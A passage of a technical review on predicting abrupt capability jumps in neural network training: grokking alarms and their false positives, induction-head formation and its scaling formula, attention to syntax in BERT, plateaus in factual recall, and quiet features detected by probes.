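where n is the number of variables and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. For the three bits above, H(all) is 2, each single bit has an entropy of 1 and each pair has 2, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. For three copies of one bit, every entropy is 1, so Ω = 1. Negative values indicate synergy and positive values redundancy.

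Clauw and colleagues grouped the 250 neurons of an MLP into 10 clusters and looked for the combination of clusters with the most synergy. They used five seeds per setting. Networks trained with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had an early peak in synergy and grokked, while those trained with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not grok. They say that confirming this pattern would take more models and statistical tests.

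The commutator defect measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, takes two batches of examples, A and B. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network trains on A and then B, and another on B and then A. The defect is

defect = distance between the two results ÷ (size of the step on A × size of the step on B)

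where each step size is measured from the shared starting weights. Suppose a network has one weight, currently 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for batch A equals the weight, and the gradient for batch B is always 1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.9 and then 0.8. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.9 and then 0.81. The results differ by 0.01, and both steps from the starting weight have size 0.1, so the defect is 1. If neither gradient changed with the weight, the order would make no difference and the defect would be 0. A large defect therefore means that the gradients change quickly from place to place.

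Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. In 12 runs on four kinds of modular arithmetic, it went off 600 to 1,600 steps before the network reached 90 per cent test accuracy, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

Spectral entropy measures how many directions a network's activity uses. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, ran 512 training examples through a one-layer transformer and recorded the 128 numbers that represent each one just before the output. They then calculated

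entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all directions) ÷ log(number of directions)

where p is the share of the variation that lies along each direction. The entropy is 1 if all directions are used equally and 0 if only one is used. In ten runs on modular addition, it dropped sharply before grokking every time, by 1,020 steps on average. The networks took 14,360 steps to grok on average, so the alarm came when about 93 per cent of the wait was over.

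Wang and colleagues proposed an alarm based on the spectral residual. They recorded the probabilities that a transformer gave to the right answers on 100 training examples and summarised their logarithms with 19 percentiles. They then fitted a linear model to how these percentiles changed over a short stretch of training. The residual is the size of the model's error. Under their main rule, the alarm goes off when the residual is more than ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive stretches.

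| Signal | Networks that grokked | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Loss oscillations | Heat map of early energy resembles heat map of final accuracy | Part of the same heat maps |
| Synergy | Early peak, five seeds per setting | Lower synergy |
| Commutator defect | Alarm in 12 of 12 runs, 600 to 1,600 steps ahead | Rises to 30 to 50 times its early level |
| Spectral entropy | Sharp drop in 10 of 10 runs, 1,020 steps ahead on average | Also drops in MLPs |
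| Spectral residual | Alarm in 4 of 5 runs, median 1,068 steps ahead | Alarm in 6 of 12 runs |

### Networks that never generalise

Most of these signals also appear in networks that never grok. Xu included two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, on which the network never generalised. The defect still grew to 30 to 50 times its early level, well past the tenfold mark. It eventually grew more than 500-fold in the networks that grokked, so the two groups are easy to separate afterwards, but their curves overlapped early in training. Xu concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

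*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tested the same alarm on two other tasks, translating short commands into sequences of actions and tracking the nesting depth of brackets. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but the evidence given is that none of those runs grokked. This doesn't rule out false positives, because the defect could have crossed the threshold in a run that never grokked.

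Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested a Fourier measure on runs that never grokked as well as runs that did. The measure is similar to the one He and colleagues used for single neurons, and is high when each neuron's weights follow one frequency. It rose before grokking in nearly all of their transformers, but it also gave false alarms in all five MLPs trained on random labels and in all seven transformers that memorised their training data without generalising.

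The five MLPs are stronger evidence than the seven transformers. The MLPs were trained on random labels, which have no rule to learn, so every alarm for them was certainly false. The transformers were trained for only 25,000 steps, and six of them had less weight decay than usual, which slows grokking. Some might have grokked with more training, in which case their alarms were early rather than false.

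Truong and colleagues found that spectral entropy also collapsed in MLPs that never grokked. In networks that did grok, the collapse came before grokking in only 5 of 10 runs on the task of combining rearrangements of five objects. They attribute the missed cases to their method, which looks for a drop over 1,000 steps and therefore works poorly when a network groks quickly.

For the spectral residual, there are enough failed runs to estimate how well an alarm predicts grokking. The main rule raised an alarm in four of the five networks that grokked and in six of the twelve that did not, so 40 per cent of its alarms were right. Since 29 per cent of all the networks grokked, an alarm raised the chance of grokking only modestly. The residual ranked the runs much better than this suggests. When a network that grokked was compared with one that did not, the one that grokked had the higher alarm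 score about 93 per cent of the time. The difficulty is choosing a threshold in advance. Wang and colleagues also found that the size of the weights was a strong indicator of which runs would grok, which makes it a simple alternative to the residual.

### When grokking counts as having happened

Xu's results for the bracket task show how much the length of a lead depends on what counts as grokking. The table gives the step of each event for three seeds at the same learning rate.

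| Seed | Alarm | Accuracy first reaches 95% | Accuracy stays above 98% for three tests in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |

The leads are 2,700 to 7,300 steps by the stricter standard, which Xu used for the main results, and 400 to 1,200 steps by the looser one. Most of the apparent warning time in these runs came after the network was already 95 per cent accurate.

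Restricted and excluded loss have the same problem. Mehendale and Chopra calculated both for 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, restricted loss had completed half its fall 1,966 steps before the networks reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and excluded loss had completed half its rise 1,026 steps before. But 3,000 steps before the networks reached 95 per cent, their average test accuracy was already 16 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. In these networks, test accuracy itself would have given an earlier warning than the halfway point of either measure.

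### Differences between seeds

A useful alarm should come earlier in networks that grok earlier. In the bracket runs above, it went off at step 200 in all three, so it could not show which would grok first. At a learning rate ten times lower, the alarms came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the networks grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000, so the earlier the alarm, the later the network grokked. Three runs are too few to establish that pattern, but they don't support using the alarm to forecast grokking.

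Xu also reports, as evidence of predictive power, that lead time grew smoothly with grokking time across learning rates. A simple curve explained between 91 and 99 per cent of the variation, depending on the task. But lead time is grokking time minus alarm time. If every alarm went off at step 200, lead time would still increase by one step for every extra step before grokking, even though the alarm couldn't be used to predict when grokking would happen. For modular arithmetic, the curve also covers only 43 of the 72 runs on operations that grok, because the others had no detectable alarm.

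Truong and colleagues also used the current entropy to forecast the time remaining until grokking. They fitted a curve to nine runs, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with each run left out in turn. The average error was 3.2 per cent for forecasts made from the last measurement before grokking. But over the whole plateau, the entropy explained only about half of the variation in the time remaining, and Truong and colleagues put the 95 per cent margin for a single run at about 6,000 steps either way. The entropy is still useful, since the parameter norm explained only about 7 per cent of the variation.

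Of the signals in this group of studies, a fall in effective rank is the most closely related to grokking, but it comes too late to give warning. Effective rank measures how many directions a weight matrix uses, and several researchers had suggested that a fall in it drives grokking. Mehendale and Chopra found a correlation of 0.99 between the timing of the steepest fall and the timing of grokking, across 29 runs that grokked between steps 6,500 and 21,000. But the steepest fall came about 900 steps after the network reached 95 per cent test accuracy. Forcing some of the matrices to have low rank from the start did not make grokking happen earlier.

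Restricted and excluded loss look more promising in the same runs. The gap between their halfway points and grokking was fairly constant, with a standard deviation of about 650 steps, even though grokking times differed by more than 14,000 steps. This suggests that measures of the circuit itself carry more information about timing than general measures of the network's activity. However, both losses still depend on key frequencies from the finished network, and their halfway points can be identified only after they have finished falling.

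### Thresholds on new runs

A threshold that works on one set of runs may fail on another. When Wang and colleagues applied their main rule unchanged to another group of seeds on the same task, it gave almost no alarms and detected none of the networks that grokked.

The Fourier measure in the MLPs had a more basic fault. The alarm was supposed to go off when the measure rose well above its values in an initial baseline period. Mehendale and Chopra found that it went off as soon as that period ended, however long they made it, so the choice of baseline length determined when the alarm went off. Anyone who tried only one length could have mistaken the alarm for an early signal.

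Their work on effective rank is a better example to follow. They defined the measure using 15 seeds and only then trained 15 more. On average, effective rank fell most steeply 964 steps after grokking in the first group and 850 steps after in the second. Although this fall comes after grokking, the same procedure would work for an early signal.

Such a test would fix the measure, the threshold and the definition of grokking using one set of runs, then apply them unchanged to new runs. The new runs should include networks that cannot generalise, such as those trained on random labels, to measure the false-alarm rate. They should also include many seeds with identical settings, because otherwise differences in learning rate or weight decay may explain the forecasts' success. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than predicting the average grokking time of the earlier runs, counted from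 the start of training or from memorisation. In Sivasankar's rerun, synchronisation failed that comparison in eight tasks out of nine.

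## Induction heads and the parts they are built from

Grokking depends on repeated training on a small dataset. Language models train on most of their text only once, so memorised answers are a less likely cause of plateaus. They still learn at least one skill, induction, abruptly and early in training. Induction means continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the same text. It depends on an induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head in different layers.

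### How the circuit works

When the tokens A B appear in a text and A later appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. An induction head raises B's score there. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", for example, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

To set its attention, a head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that token gets. In the first layer, B's key identifies it as B but doesn't show that A came before it, so a query at the second A cannot pick it out. The circuit solves this in two steps:

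1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. The information stored at B now includes "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches "preceded by A". The head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw evidence of another version of this mechanism in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position right after that copy. A measure that tracked only previous-token heads would miss this version.

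### Measuring the head and the behaviour

The standard test uses a sequence of n random tokens repeated once, so that familiar phrases are no help. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) × sum over i from n + 1 to 2n of attention from position i to position i − n + 1

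Here is a made-up example with n = 3:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | cat | sun | box | cat | sun | box |
| Position it should attend to | | | | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Attention to that position | | | | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.21 on such a short sequence, so researchers use longer sequences. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) repeated 128 random tokens, which lowers that baseline to about 0.008. They counted any head scoring above 0.3 as an induction head.

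Researchers usually score every head and track the highest score, because they can't predict where induction heads will form. Fittschen and colleagues trained a network three times from the same starting weights, changing only the token encodings, the way they split text into tokens, and the order of the data. Across the runs, induction heads formed in 12 different places, and no place had one in all three.

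The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, but a few heads in their larger models lowered it.

Copying accuracy measures the behaviour itself, using the same kind of sequence:

copying accuracy = number of tokens in the second copy that the network predicts correctly ÷ n

The network has to guess the first of these tokens because nothing has repeated yet, so a perfect induction circuit would score about 98 per cent on 50 tokens.

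### An abrupt window in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the usual unit of loss). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there.

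In the larger models this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and in the small ones between about 1 and 3 billion. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss curve, which otherwise only flattened, also had a visible bump where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and learned little from context.

The errors changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

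Two changes in the same window may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might gain a general ability to combine layers at this point, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for the largest models, most at doubling intervals, so they could not tell precisely which change came first in those models.

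### Changing the architecture

Ablation provides stronger evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. But ablating a finished model shows only what that model depends on, not whether the formation of induction heads caused the earlier jump or determined its timing.

To test that, Olsson and colleagues made the circuit easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

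new key at position j = s × key at position j + (1 − s) × key at position j − 1

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. If s is 0.2, the new key at B is 20 per cent B's own key and 80 per cent A's. A query for A then matches the key at B without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction.

With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is evidence that the difficulty of forming the circuit controls whether and when the transition happens. Smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that use information about the preceding token, so the change isn't perfectly specific. Olsson and colleagues also caution against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this experiment.

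Fittschen and colleagues gave networks the circuit before training them on new text. They trained a 12-layer network with 127 million weights on 100 million words of English, replaced its token encodings and output layer, and then trained it on the new text. After 30 million words of that text, its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a network that started from random weights.

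They then copied only parts of the first network into a random one and measured how much of this advantage remained.

| Parts copied | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |

The previous-token heads mattered more than the induction heads, which suggests that they are harder to learn or more useful to have early. The first layer matters because its MLP writes a constant signal that the previous-token heads need. Without that MLP's output, one previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head also stopped working. The circuit in this network therefore had a third part, the first-layer MLP, which a description of two heads leaves out.

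A circuit the researchers wrote into the weights by hand worked as well as the full trained network, with a perplexity of 70.5. Most of the advantage disappeared once the random networks had formed their own induction heads, after 15 to 30 million words.

### Gradual parts and a sudden whole

Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window of training, so a rising prefix-matching score gives little warning of in-context learning. An earlier signal would have to come from the parts of the induction circuit. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) studies how those parts develop in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

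Each example contained two labelled images, then a third image of the same kind as one of them. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random between examples, so the network had to read them from the sequence. It soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave about 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

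Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into three subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward, the second matches the induction head's query to the right key, and the third copies the chosen label to the output. They then used a method they call clamping, which holds part of the computation at its ideal value from the start of training while the rest learns.

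| Held at its ideal value | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Previous-token subcircuit | Matching and copying | Sharper drop |
| Copying | Previous-token subcircuit and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| Previous-token subcircuit and matching | Copying | Smooth |
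| Previous-token subcircuit and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

Matching and copying each improved gradually when the other parts already worked. The sudden drop appeared when the network had to learn two or more subcircuits together. Earlier work focused on the first two subcircuits and treated copying as easy, but here learning to copy caused a substantial part of the delay.

A simple model explains how gradual parts can produce a jump. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but three numbers are enough. Suppose a network has to make the product a × b × c equal to 1, with the loss

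loss = ½ × (1 − abc)²

Under gradient descent with very small steps, a grows at the rate (1 − abc) × b × c. Growth is slow until all three numbers have risen together, as with the relevant weights of the disjoint-PolyNet in sparse parity. If b and c are already 1, a grows at the rate 1 − a, so it rises quickly at first and then levels off. The table compares the product abc in the two cases, with every trained number starting at 0.1.

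| Time | All three learn | Only a learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Singh and colleagues criticise progress measures as correlational, even when each measurement involves an intervention. To measure how well the network could copy at each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they replaced the induction head's attention with perfect attention and recorded the loss. The loss still dropped suddenly during training, although copying on its own is learned smoothly. In ordinary training, each part's progress depends on the others, so a measure of one part also reflects delays in the others.

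The criticism matters more for explaining the jump than for predicting it. In the three-number model, each number has reached 0.25 by time 6, two and a half times its starting value, while the product is only 0.015. Measuring one part would therefore give some warning, though that measure would also rise steeply later. Clamping can't be used to monitor a run in progress, because it requires new training runs and detailed knowledge of the circuit.

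However, clamping can show why one run is slower than another. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. When they increased the number of labels, copying took much longer and matching did not. Both changes delayed the drop in the overall loss, so the loss curve alone would not show which part was responsible.

The finished network also had many redundant heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others compensated, and keeping it as the only induction head gave an accuracy of about 98 per cent. Three previous-token heads supported the induction heads in overlapping ways. A researcher who removed one head at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

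### A forecast from batch size and context size

Someone who only wants to know when induction heads will form may not need to look inside the network. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings predict most of the variation. One is the batch size B, the number of sequences per training step, and the other is the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence. Their formula is

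tokens at formation = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

They fitted it to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights, including six from Pythia, a public family of language models. They took the moment of formation to be the first bend in the curve of the highest prefix-matching score. Since e^13.26 is about 574,000, the formula gives these results for two combinations of settings:

| | Batch 16, context 1,024 | Batch 1,024, context 2,048 |
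|---|---|---|
| B^0.63 | 5.7 | 78.8 |
| C^0.38 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Tokens at formation | 46 million | 0.82 billion |
| Tokens per step | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| Steps at formation | 2,800 | 390 |

Larger batches and contexts bring formation forward when one counts steps, but delay it when one counts tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

The correlation between predicted and observed tokens was 0.986. This slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, which are known in advance. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps.

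A correlation over such a wide range can also be high despite sizeable errors. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three random seeds at each of six combinations of settings. Judging by the averages they list, the formula was off by 2 to 37 per cent.

The formula may also fail outside the conditions it was fitted to. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about a million tokens per step with a context of 8,192. For those settings the formula gives about 0.37 billion tokens, but the transition began at about 1 billion. The gap might be due to the context, which is four times the longest in the fit, or to the learning rate, which was still warming up for the first 1.5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts could delay formation, because the right token is harder to find among so many others.

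Whether induction heads form also depends on the training data. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, none formed within a billion tokens of training, probably because more than 95 per cent of such passages contain no repeated pair of tokens. In further experiments, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it each time. Both had to be high enough for induction heads to form, and reliability had the greater effect.

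Even so, the formula is a demanding baseline, since anyone can calculate it before training starts. An internal signal is worth using for forecasts only if it predicts the timing more accurately. It has the clearest opportunity to do so in runs with the same settings but different seeds, for which the formula always gives the same prediction. The standard deviation of the formation time across seeds was between about 2 and 16 per cent, so the signal would have to detect fairly small differences.

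### Head scores and copying accuracy

Aoyama and colleagues found that prefix-matching scores rose slightly before copying accuracy. They fitted a separate formula to each measure, and the coefficients give a rough idea of the lead:

| Measure | Steps at batch 16, context 1,024 | Steps at batch 1,024, context 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 2,800 | 390 |
| Average rank of the right token | 3,400 | 320 |
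| Copying accuracy | 9,200 | 450 |

The prefix-matching score's lead over accuracy is large for the small batch, but for the large one it is well within the formulas' error. The average rank uses only the network's output. It is the right token's position among all possible tokens, so it can improve while accuracy stays at zero. One model with a batch size of 512 appeared from its accuracy never to have learned to copy, but its average rank had improved abruptly. Since the average rank changed about as early as the prefix-matching score, much of that score's lead probably comes from the coarseness of accuracy, and a finer test of behaviour could provide a similar warning.

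## Syntax, factual recall and algorithmic tasks

Researchers can monitor induction heads closely because they know the circuit well. They know less about how language models handle grammar or facts, so studies of these abilities use rougher measures, such as which tokens attention heads attend to or what information a simple classifier can extract from the network's activations.

### Attention to grammatical neighbours

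In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT learns English grammar. BERT is a masked language model, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The researchers trained a 12-layer version on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds.

Their internal measure relies on dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it modifies, known as its parent. In "birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "build". Some of BERT's heads specialise in particular links, such as those between adjectives and nouns. For each head and each word, Chen and colleagues found the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. For each grammatical relation, they kept the head that found the right parent most often. The measure is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS):

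UAS = words whose parent the chosen head finds ÷ all words that have a parent

The behavioural test was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". To score a sentence, the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence scores higher, so random guessing gives 50 per cent.

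They defined the onset of a change in any curve f as the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If a score is 10, 11, 12, 30 and 35 at successive checkpoints, the onset is at 12, where the gain per checkpoint rises from 1 to 18. This rule compares all the points on a curve, so it can date an onset only in hindsight.

In all three runs, UAS jumped abruptly and levelled off before accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test, began to jump. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, with UAS rising in the first part of the drop and BLiMP accuracy in the second. The model's scores on other language tasks, after a little extra training on each, also rose along with UAS. UAS was therefore an early signal only relative to BLiMP, because the loss and the other scores changed at the same time.

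Chen and colleagues replaced both accuracy scores with continuous measures, the attention on the right word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. The jumps remained, so the order of events was not caused by accuracy being a coarse measure. Seeing the order requires closely spaced checkpoints, however. In a public set of BERT runs, both changes had already happened by step 20,000, and the saved checkpoints were too far apart to show which came first.

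### Training without the structure

To test whether grammar depends on this attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (strongest attention between each pair of grammatical neighbours, summed)

A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP accuracy at step 100,000 | BLiMP accuracy at step 300,000 |
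|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training removed the clear jump in BLiMP accuracy and lowered the final score. Intervening during training gives better evidence than removing heads from a finished model. The suppressed models still did better than chance, so they could make some grammatical judgements without the pattern.

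The penalty may also have discouraged attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically linked words are often adjacent. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grammar might depend on a closely related structure rather than exactly the one they measured.

Promoting the pattern did not clearly improve grammar, and it made the loss much worse. In those runs, BLiMP accuracy began to jump before UAS had levelled off, which suggests that the pattern only has to reach a certain strength for grammar to improve. This may help explain why final UAS had no significant correlation with BLiMP accuracy across 25 public BERT runs. That comparison covers only the finished models' performance, not when they learned grammar. Chen and colleagues report that when they moved the jump in UAS by changing the period of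 suppression, the jump in BLiMP accuracy still came after it.

Brief suppression made the jump in UAS earlier and larger. It also slightly improved the loss at step 100,000, but this benefit was gone by step 300,000. The longer the suppression lasted, the weaker the jump was after the penalty ended, and with long enough suppression it didn't appear at all. While the penalty was active, the loss had an earlier bend at about step 6,000, when the models apparently learned to use more distant words instead. Models turned out worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during that transition. A structure that normally forms at a predictable time may therefore never form if the network learns a competing strategy first.

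### Learning facts about invented people

Unlike grammar, which appeared while the loss was falling, factual recall can appear after the loss has plateaued. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A typical sentence is "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." The name and the type of attribute always come before the attribute's value, so predicting the value tests whether the model remembers the fact.

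The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 of these in training and kept five for testing. They also shuffled the order of the sentences in every biography. A model therefore could not pass the test by memorising whole sentences.

A model with no information about individuals can still learn that a degree subject is one of 100 possibilities. Its best loss on that attribute is ln 100, or about 4.6. Averaging the best losses for all six attributes gives a no-knowledge baseline, and a model must learn something about particular people to get below it.

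The main model had eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting its token encodings, and learned about 64,000 people. Its loss on the attributes soon fell to the baseline and plateaued. The model then gradually learned which attributes belonged to whom. The same three phases appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even in a network that used recurrence instead of attention.

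### Dating the recall circuit

Earlier work on similar models suggests that they recall a fact in three steps:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a person's name at its last token.
2. MLPs use the full name to look up facts about the person.
3. A later attention layer retrieves the fact that the sentence calls for and uses it to predict the answer.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the plateau occurs because step 3 takes time to learn. Training uses errors in the answer to adjust earlier parts of the network, and this correction travels back through the attention links. Until the model attends to the name when it predicts an answer, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words, and the MLPs learn little about the person.

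To find out when the circuit formed, researchers saved copies of a reference model at several points in training. They then trained a new model from the same starting weights, but throughout training they replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the saved copies produced on the same text. The rest of the new model learned normally. If the saved copy already attended to the right words, the new model should learn faster.

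Attention patterns from later copies of the reference model worked better, and most of the improvement came across copies saved during the plateau. A new model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model mostly attended to words that indicated the type of attribute, which helped it guess a plausible degree subject but gave little information about the person.

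*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which shallow transformers with a simplified form of attention learn in a similar order, first the type of fact and then the person it concerns.

The replacement experiment shows that useful attention patterns form while recall is still at the baseline. It cannot monitor a run in progress, though, because every measurement requires a new training run. Zucchet and colleagues also measured the share of attention on the name when the model predicts the first token of an answer, which is easier to track and rose throughout the plateau. The model learned to gather the name in only a few hundred training steps, so a measure of that ability alone would have risen long before recall began. The researchers note that their attention measurements are correlational and ignore what information the heads copy.

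Attention to the name also doesn't show which facts a model knows. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so a measure of the attention circuit would have stayed high. They reproduced the main effects in a small MLP with no attention, which suggests that the new facts had overwritten old ones in the model's MLPs.

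### How the data changes the plateau

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, in tests with 4,000 to 256,000 of them. The researchers shortened it by mentioning some people more often than others. They gave the i-th person a probability of appearing proportional to

i^(−α)

If α is 0, everyone appears equally often. With 64,000 people and an α of 0.7, the most frequent person appears about 700 times as often as they would if α were 0, and the least frequent about a third as often. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateaus, whatever the number of people. Larger values probably made the model overfit to a few individuals.

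This fits the idea that the plateau ends once the model has a general way of retrieving facts, which it can learn from a few familiar people and then apply to everyone. With unequal frequencies, however, the model learns about the rare people slowly after the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues therefore tried training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, this reached 95 per cent accuracy. By comparison, a model trained on only 83,000 people throughout learned 98 per cent of their attributes, or 63 per cent of those in the whole population.

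Like the formula for induction heads, these results provide a baseline for forecasts. Someone who knows the number of people and how often each appears can already estimate much of the plateau's length. Most experiments used one seed per setting, so they don't show whether measuring attention to the name would improve that estimate for a particular run.

A plateau also doesn't always mean that a circuit is nearly ready, because a simple shortcut can be enough to explain it. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) examined transformers that had to retrieve a value from earlier in a document. For thousands of training steps, some relied on position alone, copying whatever stood a fixed distance from the end. When the right value was equally likely to be in any of three places, this rule was right a third of the time, and the models' accuracy levelled off within 2 per cent of that ceiling. Meanwhile,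 their accuracy on predictions that required real matching stayed below 5 per cent. This test measured only the models' outputs, so it doesn't rule out a partly formed circuit.

### Quiet features

Algorithmic tasks make it easier to choose an internal measure, because a textbook algorithm specifies the intermediate results. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained transformers separately on each of ten such tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and searching a graph (a set of points joined by lines). They looked for intermediate results that a network represents before its loss falls, which they called quiet features.

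The clearest example is the carry in binary addition. The model writes the answer starting with the units digit. Here it adds 11 and 6:

| Digit | Units | Twos | Fours | Eights | Sixteens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number (11) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Second number (6) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Carry from the previous digit | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer (17) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In binary addition, each answer digit is 1 if an odd number of the digits above it, including the carry, are 1. A model that has computed the carry but doesn't use the two numbers' digits in that column can do no better than guess, just like a model that uses only some of the relevant bits in sparse parity. It could therefore learn to compute carries without any fall in the loss.

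To check for the carry, Naidu and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the list of numbers x inside the network at one token and computes

w · x + b

This is a weighted sum plus a constant. The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b so that the result is positive when the carry is 1 and negative when it is 0. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the answer, using 10,000 examples, and tested the best layer's probe on 1,000 other examples. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure on untrained networks.

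One comparison, across computing budgets, used models of a fixed size trained with different amounts of computation, so each point on the resulting curve is a separate model. The other came from probing checkpoints from a single run.

Quiet features appeared in both. On the addition task, for example, probes could detect the carry at early positions in the answer before the loss fell. When models with different budgets were compared, many of these features became harder to detect again after the drop in loss, perhaps because models with larger budgets represented them differently. An alarm that required a probe's accuracy to keep rising could therefore miss an ability the model already had.

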